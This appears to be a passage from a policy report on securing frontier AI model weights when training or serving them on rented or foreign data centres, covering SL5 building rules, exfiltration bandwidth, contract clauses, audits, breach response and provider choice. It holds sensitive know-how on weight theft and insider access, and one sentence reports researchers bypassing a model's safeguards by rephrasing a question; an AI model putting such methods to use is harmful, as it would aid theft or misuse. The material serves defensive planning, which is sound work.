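David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the Gulf deals in May 2025 by arguing that countries denied American chips would turn to China. Microsoft's Brad Smith had argued similarly against the diffusion rule. In their view, a data centre full of Nvidia chips keeps the host country's companies and government dependent on American technology.

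Supporters also point to money and electricity. OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). In the United States, Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia's data centres, said in 2024 that the largest new ones might wait up to seven years for a connection. The Gulf's advantage also has limits, because the Abu Dhabi campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

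The war has not ended this interest. Speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region (Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). Daniel Benaim, a former US official now at the Middle East Institute, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. He said they urgently needed to harden their infrastructure.

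The Biden administration worried about theft, so its rule included security standards and controls on weights. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries more about the leverage authoritarian governments could gain. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, he said the company opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because such governments could use control over AI's supply chain for military advantage or against democracies. In a January 2026 essay, he added that they could in principle seize the data centres and use the models inside, though he thought this less worrying than China developing its own.

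Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected in May 2025 that nobody had explained how the Gulf states would keep the chips from China. Sacks answered such fears by saying that the chips sit in server racks that weigh about two tons each and that inspectors can count. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, nonetheless describes large-scale smuggling as a problem for US export controls. Counting racks would reveal missing hardware, but not remote use by a Chinese customer or someone carrying out a copy of the weights on a drive.

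For a developer, the best argument for choosing a site in the Gulf is electricity. Capital is a weaker argument, because Gulf money can pay for data centres elsewhere, as the UAE's promise to invest in American sites shows. Keeping a country on US technology may be a good reason to sell it chips and serve models there, but it doesn't require training the next model there. The arguments about theft and leverage are strongest for training, because it puts an unreleased model on the machines.

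### How the SL5 draft would have a site built

Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. Any system with network access to protected weights or secrets must be in a "Red Zone". Areas with no network path to the weights or secrets are "Black Zones". A building can contain both kinds of zone if their networks are completely separate.

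A Red Zone is a closed shell of walls, floor and ceiling. It has no windows unless safety rules require them, and its walls keep people outside from hearing conversations inside. Pipes and cables must not leave gaps. Shielding stops radio signals from getting out, and power conditioning stops eavesdroppers from using the machines' power draw to work out what they are doing. Wireless devices are banned. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that never open at the same time, so nobody can follow a colleague in. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding.

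Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secrets are accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers. A running cluster is closer to the first case. Guards driving at 60 kilometres an hour cover 5 kilometres in five minutes, so a remote site needs its own guards.

The draft lets a developer use only some of the ICD 705 rules, depending on whether it is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and theft of research ideas. The company's chief security officer or site manager would certify the result, so outsiders would have to rely on the company unless they could inspect the building.

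Most of these features are difficult to add later, so a developer renting an existing hall should check which ones the hall lacks before signing. Building abroad adds the risk that construction workers will hide surveillance devices in the structure. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into its new Moscow embassy. A developer planning for SL5 would need its own staff to watch the construction.

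### Why the weights must stay in one building

The draft allows Red Zones in several cities, with encrypted links between them. Each link needs two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. But each weight enclave has to fit inside one facility, behind its limit on outgoing data.

Limiting how much data can leave a site conflicts with how some developers train. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. The sites have to combine their gradients after each training step, and a full set of gradients is about as large as the model. For the hypothetical model with 2 terabytes of weights and a step every 20 seconds, a site must send roughly 800 gigabits per second. A thief with access to that link could send out the whole model in 20 seconds, so a limit that allows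 ordinary training across sites is too high to prevent theft.

Developers can exchange updates between sites less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

| How often the sites exchange updates | Average rate needed | Time to steal 2 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every step (20 seconds) | 800 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
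| Every 500 steps (2.8 hours) | 1.6 gigabits per second | 2.8 hours |
| Once a day, on drives | No network link | Thief must take or copy a drive |

Even the second row needs 1,600 times the 1-megabit limit in the earlier example. With daily exchanges, each site would take 4,320 steps alone, and the sites' versions of the model might drift too far apart to combine well. Thiergart and colleagues envisage daily exchanges for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Daily exchanges are more plausible there because many of the machines only run the model and send back what it wrote, which takes far less data than gradients.

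They ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by a leading state. If such links prove safe enough, a later version could relax the rule. Until then, a developer aiming for SL5 should look for one site large enough for the whole run. Power supply therefore affects security, since a shortage of electricity at one site is a common reason to split a run. Using a single site also concentrates everything in one place for an attacker to hit.

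### Three sites compared

The table rates three possible locations for a US developer's hardware: the United States, Norway (as an example of a close ally) and Abu Dhabi. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and a particular building could be better or worse.

| Criterion | US: training | US: inference | Norway: training | Norway: inference | Abu Dhabi: training | Abu Dhabi: inference |
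|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to attack | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Risk of seizure | Good | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Alliances | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Vetted staff | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Power | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Time to destroy keys | Good | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |

Norway belongs to NATO and has plentiful hydropower, but it borders Russia and has a small workforce. Abu Dhabi rates poorly because of Iran's missiles and the host government's power over the building and staff.

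Inference usually rates better because a developer can divide it among many small sites, redirect customers when one fails, and choose which models to send. However, an inference site is easier to steal from in one respect, because a single server can hold the complete model, whereas a training cluster often spreads it over many. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of chip memory, just enough for the hypothetical model's weights. A developer serving customers from the Gulf should send only models whose theft it could tolerate, such as older or smaller ones.

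For training, the choice may be between waiting for power at home and starting sooner in the Gulf. Suppose Abu Dhabi is ready now and a US site would take another 180 days. If the yearly chance of a disabling strike is 10%, the chance during a 100-day run is about 2.8%. With a daily copy stored elsewhere and the 61-day delay calculated earlier, the expected delay from strikes is less than two days, so Abu Dhabi is much the better choice if loss of service is the only concern.

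The risk of theft can change which site is better, because a backup can't undo a theft. If waiting 180 days would cost the developer $2 billion and theft of the model would cost it $20 billion, Abu Dhabi is the worse choice if it raises the chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points. If a stolen model could also do $200 billion of harm to other people, counting that harm lowers the threshold to about 1 point. A developer that considers only its own losses will accept sites that are too dangerous for everyone else.

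## Writing the contract and checking that it is kept

Most of the protections described so far depend on the provider, so a developer should write them into the contract and then check that the provider does what it promised.

### What each clause is for

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is a useful model, although its purchasing rules mostly concern chips and components and often just point to a US government guide on supply-chain risk. One control lists what a purchase contract should contain, including the security functions, how strong they must be, the evidence that they work, who is responsible for them and the tests the customer will run before accepting delivery.

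The clause "The provider will log all access" only names a function. A better clause specifies that the log covers every door, login and opened server, and that a copy reaches the developer within a minute. It also states that the developer will stage a test entry before paying the first month's rent.

| Clause | What it should require | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hardware | No other customer on the servers, switches or storage; fresh firmware on delivery | Another customer leaves malicious code behind |
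| Named sites | A list of buildings, and of countries from which staff log in | The provider moves work somewhere the developer has ruled out |
| Staff vetting | A list of everyone with access, each checked to an agreed level | Unknown people can reach the machines |
| Access logs | Live copies in storage that only the developer controls | An insider edits the record |
| Audit and inspection | Unannounced visits by experts the developer chooses | The provider's account is wrong or out of date |
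| Notice | Word of a suspected breach within 24 hours, and of a lawful order as soon as the law allows | The developer keeps using a compromised cluster |
| Change of ownership | Advance notice and a right to leave without penalty | A rival or a foreign state buys the provider |
| Flow-down | The same duties for landlords, guards and repair firms | A subcontractor ignores the rules |
| Wiping | Destruction of keys and drives in front of a witness | The next owner of a drive recovers the weights |
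| Exit | Long notice from the provider, and a quick way out for the developer if security fails | The developer loses its cluster mid-run, or can't leave an unsafe one |

An earlier customer can leave altered firmware on a rented server. In 2019 Eclypsium, a hardware security company, rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management computer and gave the server back. When Eclypsium rented the same machine again, the change was still there. IBM then started reinstalling this firmware between customers.

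Wiping has to cover drives that fail during the run as well as those left at the end. In a cluster of 12,500 servers with eight drives each, where 1% of drives fail in a year, about 270 would fail during a 100-day run. A technician can't wipe a drive that no longer responds. If the developer encrypted everything on the drive, it can destroy the key. Otherwise the provider should shred the drive on site and report its serial number.

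The SL5 draft would have the supplier name every person authorised to work on the system, so that the customer can check that each one has been screened. The customer can't check this if the contract only promises that "all staff are vetted".

The clause on lawful orders can't override a secrecy law, but it can oblige the provider to refer officials to the developer where possible, hand over no more than the order requires, and tell the developer as soon as the secrecy requirement ends.

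European banks already have contract terms similar to the ones here that providers may call impossible. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for critical computing services to include inspection rights and a transition period at exit, and to state the countries or regions where the provider works. The bank and the provider may agree on other checks instead if an inspection would affect the provider's other customers. A provider has less reason to ask for that exception when an AI developer has a data hall to itself.

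### Subcontractors, buyers and lenders

In the earlier example of a shortened access list, 10 of the 75 people are repair contractors and another 10 are guards or cleaners. If outside firms employ all 20, more than a quarter of the people with access work under contracts that the developer did not sign. A flow-down clause requires the provider to put the developer's terms into those contracts.

The SL5 draft extends flow-down to "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". For a rented cluster, the chain might run from the neocloud to its landlord, then to a security company, then to an agency that supplies weekend guards. The developer has no contract with the agency, so it usually can't sue it. But the developer can ask for a term in each subcontract that lets it enforce the security duties directly. It should also make the provider liable for its subcontractors' failures, so that the provider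 has a reason to check on them.

Ownership can change anywhere in the chain. In 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, the landlord of several of its data centres, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal. The clause on change of ownership should therefore cover the landlord too. The draft's supplier reviews assess foreign ownership, control and influence, and how well each supplier checks its own suppliers.

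Neoclouds often borrow against their chips, and a lender could take the chips if the neocloud fails to pay. The developer can ask the lender to sign a non-disturbance agreement, a promise to honour the rental after a default. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic added to its prospectus in November, which says that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if a provider's financing is no longer available. One provider, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

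### What the common certificates test

Providers often answer security questions with a certificate. The three that a developer will see most often test different things.

| Certificate | What the outside checker examines | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether the company's controls meet criteria set by the US accountants' institute | Subcontractors, and any system outside the company's own description |
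| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working process for finding and managing security risks | Controls that the company has given reasons for excluding |
| FedRAMP High | A cloud service's compliance with about 400 US government controls, including a yearly attack test | Commercial services outside the approved boundary |

For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, an accounting firm judges the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests a sample of them over a period, usually between three months and a year. Only the security criteria are compulsory, so a report may not cover confidentiality or availability. A neocloud can also exclude its landlord, and therefore the building's guards, from the report. The developer should ask for the full Type 2 report, then read the description of the system, the list of excluded suppliers and the failures that the auditor found.

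An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. The standard lists 93 controls, but the provider chooses among them based on its own assessment of its risks. A provider could therefore pass without ever considering that a technician might steal a customer's weights.

FedRAMP High, the US government's approval for its most sensitive unclassified data, is the most demanding of the three. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full SL5 standard partly on it. But FedRAMP High still relies heavily on a security plan that the provider writes. The Pentagon's cloud approvals build on FedRAMP, and the security plan in which Microsoft failed to mention its foreign engineers was part of that process.

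The three certificates are good evidence that a provider does the basics, such as closing old accounts and fixing known flaws. A provider without any of them is probably not ready to host frontier weights. However, none of them corresponds to a RAND security level, and none involves testing whether a server would resist a skilled technician working for a foreign state.

### The exit terms between Anthropic and SpaceX

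Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show how an exit clause can affect a developer and how hard it can be for outsiders to learn the terms. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic said it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Three months earlier Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic "evil". Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX's own AI products had never attracted enough users to fill the data centre.

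SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May, quoted by Willison (2026), gave the terms mentioned earlier of $1.25 billion a month and 90 days' notice on either side. Eight days later, Musk wrote that the deal was really a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period and that SpaceX had wanted the short term, according to Quartz (2026). SpaceX then added to its prospectus that neither side could give notice during the first three months, as The Information notes.

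By October the two companies had signed larger agreements. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compare the terms that each company published.

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Earliest date for notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
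| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and the end of May 2027 |

Musk also said publicly that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. No such right appears in the published descriptions of the agreements, so there is no good evidence that it is in the contract. If it were, SpaceX might be able to act at once instead of waiting 90 days. A provider can have good reasons to stop a dangerous model, but "harms humanity" is too vague for a contract. Such a clause should specify who decides, on what evidence, and how long the developer has to remove its checkpoints.

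Ninety days may or may not be enough. If a developer needs W days to find a replacement cluster and gets N days' notice, its run stands still for at most

W − N days

or not at all if N is larger. With the 60-day wait assumed earlier, 90 days' notice gives the developer time to move. If a shortage of chips stretched the wait to 180 days, the run could lose 90 days, unless it finished before the notice ran out.

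On a podcast in November, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could give notice when computing is scarce and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. At October's rate, that would be $6.2 billion to $9.3 billion a month. Musk replied that the clause is also a risk for SpaceX, which would lose revenue if computing became plentiful and cheap, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

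Legally Musk is right, but a shortage would hurt Anthropic more than SpaceX. In a letter to the US securities regulator in June, SpaceX wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing was scarce. The same scarcity would make it hard for Anthropic to find a replacement. SpaceX still has a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, since one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. It has less reason to keep the price unchanged.

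Anthropic's contract with Amazon has the opposite problem, since Anthropic can cancel it only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix. A developer concerned about security would want something in between:

- a year's notice from the provider, or at least enough to finish any run in progress
- thirty days' notice from the developer if the provider breaks a security clause
- a fixed price, and help with moving, until the last day

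The provider will charge for accepting the greater risk. Flexibility is already expensive. Anthropic says its short-term computing, $5.0 billion worth in the third quarter, "costs significantly more" than the long-term kind. Long commitments are risky too, because many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their spending or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

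### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. It also says they may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, which "could inform their competitive strategies". Forlini adds that all three have invested in Anthropic and buy its products, so they would also lose something if it did badly.

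The usage records that would help a foreign intelligence service would also help a competitor. A provider that sees 100,000 chips run for 100 days, each doing about 0.9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, can calculate that the run used roughly 8 × 10²⁶ operations. It could also guess the release date months ahead.

A contract can restrict the provider to using the developer's usage data for billing, maintenance and security, and bar it from sharing that data with its own AI researchers. The developer will struggle to check this, because nobody outside a rival company can see why it changed its plans. Favouritism in allocating chips is easier to detect. If the contract reserves particular chips, the developer's software can count them every day by their built-in identities and alert the developer when any are missing.

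SpaceX's recent behaviour is evidence that providers don't always put themselves first. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing to those two companies, and that Musk has sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects. That could change if SpaceX's own models became more profitable than renting out computing. In its June letter to the regulator, SpaceX named its own models as a possible use for Anthropic's capacity.

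### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key, the secret Microsoft's systems used to certify logins, and could forge logins with it. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work on business and government email too.

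Microsoft had not noticed the break-ins when the US State Department detected them on 15 June, about a month after they began. The department had paid extra for detailed logs of which programs opened which emails, and its staff had written their own rule to flag unusual access. Customers with the standard service did not have those logs. By the time Microsoft shut the hackers out, they had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

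The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in an April 2024 report that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys after a manual replacement caused an outage. The board found that other large cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked.

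Microsoft also never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked through a file saved during a software crash in April 2021. It later admitted it had found no such file containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until March 2024. It no longer had the logs that might have shown how the key was taken. Exchange Online, the email service involved, held SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification and FedRAMP approval at the time.

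Microsoft has since given standard customers many of the detailed logs and doubled the time it keeps them to 180 days. In November 2023 it began a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, and in 2024 it tied part of its executives' pay to security. It now stores its signing keys in special hardware that replaces them automatically. By April 2025 it had moved the service that signs consumer logins into confidential virtual machines, which use the kind of hardware isolation described earlier.

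These changes address the known causes of the theft, but most of the evidence for them comes from Microsoft's own progress reports. The programme was 20 months old when ProPublica exposed the company's use of poorly qualified escorts for the Pentagon. Outside scrutiny has also weakened, because the US government dismissed the review board's members in January 2025.

Like the State Department, a developer should get the detailed logs and write its own alarms, so that it doesn't rely on the provider to notice a theft first. The suspected leak came more than two years before anyone discovered the intrusion, so keeping logs for 180 days is not enough. Keeping them until three years after the contract ends would be safer.

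### Inspections, attack tests and logs

The SL5 draft allows for inspections at random, at fixed intervals or after a warning sign. Random inspections work well against widespread tampering. If someone has altered 1% of the 12,500 servers, an inspector who opens 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server, but the chance is only 2.4% if just one server has been altered. Inspectors should therefore also open servers that technicians have recently repaired, because a repair is the easiest opportunity to add a device.

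Inspectors should check people and procedures too. They can pick ten names from the badge log and ask for their vetting records, or arrive at 3 a.m. to see whether two technicians are on duty. The contract has to allow unannounced visits.

In an outside attack test, the developer hires specialists to try to steal something. Cloud providers commonly let customers attack their own virtual machines but not the control plane or the building, so the developer needs written permission to attack those too. The developer can plant a 2-terabyte file of random numbers that looks like a checkpoint, then ask the testers to get it out by bribing a volunteer, posing as a repair crew or breaking into the management network. The draft also calls for regular tests of whether data can leave.

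A failed attack is weaker evidence of security than it seems. A team that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail three attempts in a row about 5% of the time. The more useful results are the weaknesses that the testers find and how long the provider takes to notice them. The first test should happen before any real weights arrive.

Log review is the only one of these checks that runs every day. To stop the provider from rewriting old entries, the logging system can add to each entry a fingerprint calculated from that entry and the one before it:

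hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is a function that gives a completely different result if any part of its input changes. If the provider later alters an entry, every fingerprint after it stops matching the developer's copy.

This doesn't help if the provider never records the event. The developer can look for gaps by comparing records from different sources. If its own software detects 62 servers going offline in a week, but the provider has repair tickets for only 61, someone should find out what happened to the other one, starting with the door records and camera footage from the time it was offline.

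### After a breach

The provider's 24 hours to notify the developer should start when it first suspects a breach, because confirming one can take weeks and the developer may have its own deadlines. Signatories of the EU's code of practice, for example, must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

A thief with a fast connection can copy a model in less than half an hour, so even prompt notice will probably come too late to save that copy. It can still protect later, more valuable checkpoints. The developer should agree on the response with the provider in advance:

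1. Stop sending keys to the affected machines and cut their outgoing connections.
2. Save the logs and the contents of memory before anyone restarts a server.
3. Replace every key and password that the intruder could have seen.
4. Compare the checkpoints with copies held elsewhere, and restart from one made before the break-in.
5. Let outside investigators question the provider's staff and examine its equipment.

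The provider may resist the last step because the investigators could find evidence for a lawsuit. The contract should therefore require cooperation even while the two companies are in dispute.

Winning a lawsuit wouldn't recover the weights. A court can order a thief to delete a file, but it can't know how many copies exist, and a foreign intelligence service will ignore the order. Damages may not cover the loss either. Standard cloud terms often limit the provider's liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, as Amazon's customer agreement does. If the developer paid $1 billion and the theft cost it $20 billion, it would recover at most 5%. Even without a limit, the developer could recover only as much as the provider could pay, and a neocloud with large debts might go bankrupt before paying.

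Penalties for theft also give providers only a weak incentive to prevent it. Suppose a provider would owe $1 billion for a theft, the yearly chance of one is 1%, and investigators would trace one theft in ten back to the provider. Its expected cost is $1 million a year. Hiring 15 more technicians at $100,000 each, so that nobody works alone, would cost $1.5 million a year. A provider that considered only its own costs would not hire them.

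Penalties are more useful to the developer when they apply to lapses it can see. If the provider owes $100,000 for every shift on which a technician enters the hall alone, and the door records show each one, 15 such shifts cost the provider $1.5 million, as much as the extra staff.

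## Choosing between renting, leasing and building, and how many providers to use

A developer can depend less on a provider's promises by running more of the site itself. That usually takes longer, and the developer may lose the help of an experienced provider's security team. It also has to decide whether to use one provider or several.

### Five arrangements compared

The table adds government-run facilities to the four arrangements described at the start. The entries are judgements, and the times run from signing a contract to using the first chips.

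| Arrangement | Security | Speed | Cost | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Well-tested machines, but many staff and often a rival's ownership | Weeks to months | High, with large minimum payments | Provider has government contracts to protect |
| Neocloud | Varies most between companies | Weeks, if chips are free | High on short contracts | May depend on one government customer |
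| Leased data centre | Developer can shape the building and the staff rules | One to three years | Lower per chip, with commitments of 5 to 20 years | Landlord, operator and chip owner can each receive orders |
| Owned data centre | Fewest outsiders, but only as good as the developer's own team | Two to five years | Lowest in the long run, highest at the start | Mainly the governments of the developer and the site |
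| Government-run facility | Strong guards and counterintelligence, but the host can reach everything | Unproven for frontier training | Depends on who pays | One government controls the whole site |

Renting is by far the fastest option when a provider has chips to spare. Anthropic signed its first agreements with SpaceX in May 2026, and the capacity was due to build up during May and June, according to the prospectus text that Willison quotes. OpenAI will wait much longer for a campus in Ohio, on which it signed a 20-year lease in August 2026. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and that construction will last until 2032. At the Norwegian ratio of chips to power, 800 megawatts could run about 350,000 chips.

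A lease may not give the developer control of the building. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own and operate the Ohio campus. OpenAI expects the campus to have 2,500 permanent maintenance jobs. The campus is on federal land, according to Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*. The US government could therefore put pressure on the project as a landowner as well as through the law.

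A provider can also prompt government pressure on a developer. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that a warning from Amazon led to the export controls of June 2026. Amazon's researchers had reportedly got past Fable's safeguards just by rephrasing a question. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, so it had a lot to lose from the controls. It may have been right to report a dangerous flaw, but a developer shouldn't assume that a provider with a stake in its success will keep quiet about problems with its models.

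### What Anthropic Direct changes

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has more control over its sites but does not own the buildings. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) describes a plan for sites in Texas and New York as the first large build-out that Anthropic took on directly rather than through a cloud partner. Fluidstack develops the sites, and the first facility under the new approach opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub.

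Anthropic secures the building first and orders the chips later, usually 12 to 18 months before it needs them. Its partners find the land and power and run the data centres. Forlini puts the rent under five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. As these sites open, Anthropic expects them to replace some of its expensive short-term computing.

More sites may follow. In August 2026 Anthropic, Macquarie and Singapore's GIC announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop, operate and lease data centres built for Anthropic. Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the company. Macquarie (2026) gave no sites or dates. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks for Anthropic to lease up to a gigawatt from another developer so that it relies less on cloud providers.

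The clearest security gain from a dedicated site is that Anthropic can influence its design before construction, asking for shielding, double-door entrances and a physical limit on outgoing data. A dedicated site also removes the risk that another customer will leave malicious code on a server. A rival such as Google can no longer see how many chips a training run uses, unless it monitors the chips it supplies.

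The control plane is harder to judge from outside. If Anthropic runs this software itself, a cloud company's engineers lose their remote access to the cluster. If Fluidstack runs it, Anthropic has replaced the cloud company's engineers with Fluidstack's, and Fluidstack may have less experience defending against spies. Anthropic has said only that other companies operate the sites on its behalf, which could be true in either case.

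The direct option does little to reduce the number of people with physical access to the hardware. Anthropic expected the Texas and New York project to create about 800 permanent jobs. If one in ten of those workers could open a server, 80 people would have that access, slightly more than the 75 in the earlier example. Anthropic could employ the technicians itself, but it has not said that it will.

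The new arrangement also brings in more companies. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains that a separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows money to buy racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The racks are collateral, so the lenders have a claim on them if Anthropic stops paying. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on data centres it doesn't own, some of which house TPUs that Anthropic leases. Google therefore still has financial leverage over Anthropic's supply of computing, even where its engineers have no access. The leases should give Anthropic time to wipe the machines before a lender removes them.

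Foreign ownership also needs checking. Singapore's state investor GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, will own part of Theseus. Investors normally can't log in to the machines, but they may be able to replace the managers who can. Bloomberg Government described Fluidstack in 2025 as a British company. If its British staff can control an American site remotely, the UK's warrants and secret notices could reach that site, as they did the Abu Dhabi cluster in the earlier example.

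### Owning the sites

A developer that owns and staffs its data centres has no landlord, outside operator or chip lessor. Nobody can end its lease or offer its chips to a higher bidder. It also decides who repairs the servers and can dismiss a technician without persuading another company to do so.

Among frontier developers, Google and SpaceX come closest to owning their sites. Ownership removes the risk from another company's insiders but not from the developer's own, as Google found with its former engineer Linwei Ding.

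An owner can give up some of the advantage by renting out capacity. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II in 2026 when it began renting part of its capacity at Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic. Once a rival's software runs at the same site, the owner needs the same separation between customers as a cloud provider.

Few developers could afford to own everything. The power plant and transmission lines for OpenAI's Ohio campus will cost about $37 billion, excluding chips. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant. If SB Energy had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up a shortfall of up to $105 billion. A developer that owned such a campus would bear that risk itself or need a backer, which would have some influence over its plans.

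For a developer that can wait a year or two, the best compromise is usually to lease a site and have its own employees run the control plane and make up half of each repair crew. This removes most of the provider's power over the machines and costs much less than buying the building.

### Training in a government-run facility

Some writers expect or want governments to take over frontier training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

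Forethought, a British research organisation, has examined several versions of an international AGI project. Its paper *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first developer of AGI could in effect become a world government, the case for a temporary project led by a coalition of democracies is stronger. *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. Forethought has also discussed Intelsat, the body that countries set up in 1964 to share communications satellites, as a model.

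These plans for who should develop AI would also change who guards the machines. A government can give its staff security clearances, investigate foreign spies and defend a site with soldiers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that SL5 would require AI developers, hyperscalers and the US government to work together.

Thiergart also explained why ordinary government security methods would work badly for AI companies. Clearances take too long, and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Dividing secret work so that each person knows only a small part would slow down research. Few leading engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. A site could avoid some of these problems by clearing only the people who work in the building and having researchers elsewhere send jobs through a narrow, monitored connection.

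The US government has failed before to protect sensitive data in its custody. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, took many of its secret files. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A frontier training site would be an even more attractive target.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares the security of one project with that of several. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, though not necessarily fewer components overall. It would have more resources, but a government could also help several companies with security. It might provoke larger and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready. Forethought finds the overall effect on security unclear and tentatively opposes centralising, mainly because one project would concentrate too much power.

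The concern about power also applies when the landlord is a government. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had to threaten the company through blacklists and contractors, and a court blocked the widest ban. A government that ran the building could stop the training run the same day and keep the machines during the legal dispute. A developer should accept such a site only if it fears foreign spies much more than it fears its host, and only with written limits on when officials may stop the run or copy the weights.

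OpenAI set a small-scale precedent in January 2025, when it agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory with about 2,500 AI chips. But that model was already trained and was for the laboratory's scientists to use, and a frontier training run needs many times as many chips.

### How many providers to use

Every provider that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so each one gives a thief another place to steal them. But a developer with several providers can continue some of its work if one cuts it off.

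Suppose that each provider has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a thief and a 5% chance of cutting the developer off, and that these events are independent. With n providers, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

A developer with three equal providers loses most of its capacity only if at least two cut it off. The chance of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

| Equal providers | At least one theft | Loss of more than half of capacity | Loss of any capacity |
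|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Two | 4.0% | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Three | 5.9% | 0.7% | 14.3% |

Using two providers seems to carry a lower risk of serious loss than using three, but only because losing one of two leaves exactly half the capacity, which is not counted as serious. The chance of losing one of the two is 9.5%, and half the capacity may not be enough to continue a large run.

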